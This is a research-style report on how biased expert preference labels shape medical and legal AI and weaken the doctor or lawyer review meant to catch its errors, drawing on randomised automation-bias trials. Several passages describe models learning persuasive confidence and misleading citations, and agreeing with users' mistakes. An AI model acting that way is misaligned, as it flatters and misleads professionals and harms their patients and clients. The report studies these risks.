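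Franzone and colleagues tested whether their reward models could choose between existing answers, but did not use them to produce better ones. A developer could do this before any further training by generating 16 answers to each legal question and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Lawyers would then check these answers and a random selection of the others for serious errors, without knowing which were which. If the true error rates were 10% among the selected answers and 5% among the random ones, the developer would need about 430 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

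## What biased labels do to the doctor or lawyer who relies on the system

Developers of medical AI expect doctors to review every output and take responsibility for it, as Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) note in *First, do NOHARM*. Lawyers likewise answer for whatever they file. Their review might limit the effect of biased labels if they catch the system's mistakes, but they resemble the people who labelled the training data. Those labellers partly reward features such as length and a confident tone, and training can strengthen those features. If the same features also persuade the doctor or lawyer, they will miss the errors that the labellers missed.

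Training on biased labels can weaken a doctor's review even if it adds no new errors. Suppose a system makes an obvious error in 5% of its answers and a subtle one in another 5%. Doctors notice 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, both when they label answers and when they review them. Training on their labels cuts obvious errors to 1% of answers and leaves subtle ones at 5%.

| | Before training | After training |
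|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error | 10% | 6% |
| Share of errors that the reviewing doctor catches | 55% | 32% |
| Answers whose error reaches the patient | 4.5% | 4.1% |

Training reduced the system's errors by 40% but the errors that reach patients by only 9%, because it mostly removed errors that the doctor would have caught anyway. If subtle errors had also risen from 5% to 6%, the rate of errors reaching patients would have been higher than the 4.9% before training, even though the system would still have been more accurate overall.

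The evidence for the first two steps is uneven. The longer answers that experts choose may sometimes be better, and most training experiments used general questions. Researchers have tested the last step, whether reviewers accept wrong advice, in randomised trials.

### Deliberately biased predictions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients struggling to breathe and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI and six with a model's prediction, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased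 model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. Without AI, clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

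| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, a difference that could be due to chance, even though they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, that should have exposed the biased models. The harm from the biased predictions was also larger than the benefit from the standard ones. Without heatmaps, the average benefit would disappear if about one prediction in five were biased.

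Experience helps doctors catch a system's errors, but not enough to make it safe to rely on their checks. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

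In both experiments, the advice consisted of ratings or categories, not prose, so clinicians can follow wrong advice without being persuaded by fluent writing. This makes review a weaker safeguard in general, but it is not evidence that the features that win votes also mislead reviewers.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar trial, run with a language model in 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Everyone could ignore the recommendations and use ordinary reference material.

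Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. However, the comparison group received good advice, so some of the gap may come from physicians missing out on that help rather than being misled by the errors.

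Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separated these two effects by recording physicians' answers before they saw any advice. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw the answer chosen by CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages from them. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

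The next table covers the cases in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: physician gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No citation seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

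Physicians were about four times as likely to accept good advice as bad when it came without a supportive citation, but they accepted both at nearly the same rate when it came with one. Their trust was reasonable on average, since CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the top row, but such trust is most harmful when a citation accompanies wrong advice.

Citations may also influence preference labels, since some clinicians on MedArena gave references as a reason for their votes. A model trained on such votes could learn to add citations that look relevant but do not prove the point, and these could reassure the reviewing doctor. Chanda and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they did not vary the citations experimentally. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to agree with it may have read the cited passages more generously.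 The 65% figure also rests on only 23 decisions.

There is less evidence on the effect of fluency. *Augmentation or erosion* describes it as plausible that assured language increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong advice in confident and in hesitant wording, and compare how many accept each version.

Experts' labels do not always fail when their reviews do. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they read a biased response, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help. But they were much more likely to rate those responses negatively, so their votes would probably have counted against the biased advice.

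### A second opinion from other models

Hospitals could give physicians a warning that does not depend on how convincing the advice sounds. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

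The trial cannot show whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light made the difference. The light also depends on the other models detecting the error. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found that medical advice improved more when models from different companies reviewed each other's work than when models reviewed their own, which suggests that different companies' models make partly independent errors. But if several companies trained their models on votes from doctors with the same blind spot, the light could be green for the errors that the reviewing doctor is also likely to miss.

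### When decision support helps

In other trials, doctors' main problem was that they ignored good advice. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six cases and let half of them use a language model as well as ordinary references. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists that also found no average gain from AI help, because the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight.

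Later trials were more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two. In one, physicians with GPT-4 planned patients' care better but took longer. In the other, from 2026, AI help improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 American generalists to write plans for cases that family doctors had referred to specialists. Each physician completed two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI. Physicians still left out many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions. Adding all of its suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced plans that scored higher than either the physicians' originals or GPT-5.4's own.

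These scores depend on expert opinion too. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and an automatic grader scored the plans against those ratings. Eight language models had suggested the actions, which may have favoured plans written with AI help. The specialists agreed closely, but the researchers did not follow any patients.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Penda's clinics are staffed mostly by clinical officers, who train for three years and are not physicians. According to physician reviewers, clinicians with an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, which works out to about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits.

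Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then randomised 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without a nearly identical tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). In the 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

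The trial found a clear improvement in experts' ratings but not in patients' health. This doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong, because most patients recover from common illnesses whatever the clinician writes down, and treatment failed too rarely for the trial to detect a modest benefit. The result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Still, a developer who had only the experts' ratings could easily have overestimated the benefit to patients.

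In an earlier study of Penda's clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had consulted GPT-4o. They judged 115 of its responses potentially harmful, and clinicians had fully or partly followed 67 of these (58%). In 547 visits, the clinician's own notes already contained a risk to the patient, and the tool helped reduce it in only 118 (22%). Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

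The contrast between 58% and 22% is less alarming than it looks. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that GPT-4o had mostly failed to object to a problem, such as a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who simply kept that treatment may have been counted as following harmful advice. Training on approval can encourage a model to agree with a user's mistake, although the study gives no evidence that preference labels caused it here.

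Comparisons between these trials are tentative, but the share of wrong advice seems to matter most. Researchers planted errors in half the cases in the Pakistani trial. In the Kenyan randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians with more to learn from the system, such as clinical officers without a senior colleague to ask or generalists with a specialist's case, may also benefit more. A system with biased labels could give mostly sound advice to clinicians who have much to learn from it and still be dangerous for the minority of patients whom the bias affects, because an average gain in accuracy can hide the harm to them.

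### Trials of legal work

Trials of AI in legal work have measured speed more precisely than errors. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to work with or without GPT-4 and graded the results without knowing who had used it. The 60 students each completed four tasks, including a contract and a client memo (Legal Futures, *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*). GPT-4 made them between 12% and 32% faster, depending on the task, but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly.

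A follow-up trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, compared two newer tools with no AI on six tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves. The trial involved 127 students at two American universities, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Michigan Law (2025) reports that the work was considerably better with AI on four of the six tasks, mostly those related to litigation, but not on the contract-drafting task.

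Vincent and o1-preview both improved the clarity, organisation and professionalism of students' work. Vincent's effect on accuracy was mixed. Students who used it submitted about as many invented facts or sources as students without AI, while those who used o1-preview submitted more than Vincent's users. These errors remained after the students had a chance to check their work. A supervising lawyer who judges a memo partly by its polish would therefore have less reason to trust that judgement when its author used AI.

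Retrieved sources may have reduced Vincent's invented material, since students can check them. But the dermatology trial suggests that a real source can also lend support to a claim it does not establish.

In a 2026 trial, Nick Bednar and colleagues at the University of Minnesota tested whether using AI leaves lawyers less able to spot its mistakes later. About 100 law students completed four connected tasks, according to the website Midwest Frontier AI. One group could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and the other could use it only for editing at the end. Using AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and early use did not reduce students' later understanding of the legal principles, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. The researchers thought AI had helped students understand the governing law. This is encouraging because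 a reviewer who understands the law is better placed to question a wrong answer.

These trials tested AI tools as they normally work, without planting errors in their advice, so they cannot show how often a lawyer would accept a confident misstatement of the law. Practising lawyers might also do better or worse than students.

### From the label to the client

Most of these trials varied the advice, not the labels behind it. Jabbour and colleagues came closest by training models to be biased, but they chose the bias themselves instead of letting it arise from experts' choices. The claim that biased preference labels lead to a biased system, which misleads a professional and harms a client, is therefore an inference from separate studies.

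The evidence is stronger for some links than for others. Randomised trials show that wrong advice can change clinicians' decisions, and in the study of health-care costs by Obermeyer and colleagues, doctors corrected little of a bias that came from the training label. The evidence that training makes a system more persuasive is weaker, because later work questioned the experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained. The last link, from a changed decision to harm, is the hardest to measure. Even a trial with almost 10,000 patients did not settle whether the tool it tested helped them.

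A hospital and a developer could test most of the chain together. The developer would train two copies of one model, one on doctors' ordinary votes and the other on the same votes corrected after careful review. The hospital would randomly assign doctors to one copy or the other, and pharmacists and specialists who did not know which copy each doctor had used would count the errors in the final plans. If doctors removed the first copy's extra errors, their checking would be working as a safeguard. If those errors remained in the plans, correcting the labels would be the better fix.

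### When advised decisions become the next labels

Hospital records become training data, and once clinicians use AI, those records partly reflect its advice. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the trial of biased predictions, gives the example of a dataset in which doctors underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on that dataset could predict too low a risk for women, and doctors who rely on it could make the original bias worse, as Malcom and Smith report.

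A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose two groups of patients all have heart failure, but one has typical symptoms and the other has unusual ones. A system learns to give each group the diagnosis that doctors gave it most often. Suppose also that doctors respond to the system's advice at the overall rates in the dermatology trial. In that trial, doctors who were wrong accepted correct advice 64% of the time, and doctors who were right gave in to wrong advice 35% of the time.

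| | Typical symptoms | Unusual symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whom doctors miss without AI | 20% | 60% |
| Patients whom the system misses | 0% | 100% |
| Patients whom doctors miss after seeing its advice | 7% | 74% |

The system helps where most doctors were already right and does harm where most were wrong. Judged by the records, it also looks better in both groups. For patients with unusual symptoms, the system agreed with 60% of the old diagnoses and agrees with 74% of the new ones, even though doctors now miss more cases.

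If doctors' own judgement stays the same, retraining on the new records leaves the figure at 74%. But if new doctors learn from those records and come to miss 74% of such patients without AI, the next two rounds raise the figure to 83% and then 89%. Real systems and doctors are less predictable, and the example leaves out patients who return with worse symptoms, whose later diagnoses could correct the records.

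Preference labels can enter the same loop if a developer treats every draft a doctor approves as a preferred answer. AI graders may add to the problem. In the study of 39,849 visits in Kenya, GPT-4.1 estimated that clinicians who used AI made 22% fewer treatment errors than those who did not, while physicians estimated 13% fewer.

Developers can limit the feedback loop by recording a doctor's opinion before showing any advice, as Chanda and colleagues did, and by training on that first opinion. They can also withhold advice in a small random share of suitable cases. Labels from those cases would still contain the doctors' original biases, but the system would not have added to them.

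### Who must check the labels

In the European Union, the duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to manage how they label data, look for biases and keep errors to a minimum. The article covers AI that helps judges research or apply the law, and AI medical devices that need outside certification, but generally not tools that lawyers use for their own clients. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that on 29 June the EU delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for courts, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, including medical devices. The delay left the data duties for stand-alone systems unchanged, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.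 For medical devices, the provisional deal in May allowed the EU to limit the Act's requirements where device law already imposes similar ones, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) explains. The United States had no equivalent federal duty for clinical or judicial AI as of 2025. The Food and Drug Administration can examine a manufacturer's data when it reviews a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software if professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics guidance similarly makes lawyers responsible for checking what AI produces, but does not require anyone to check the labels used to train it.
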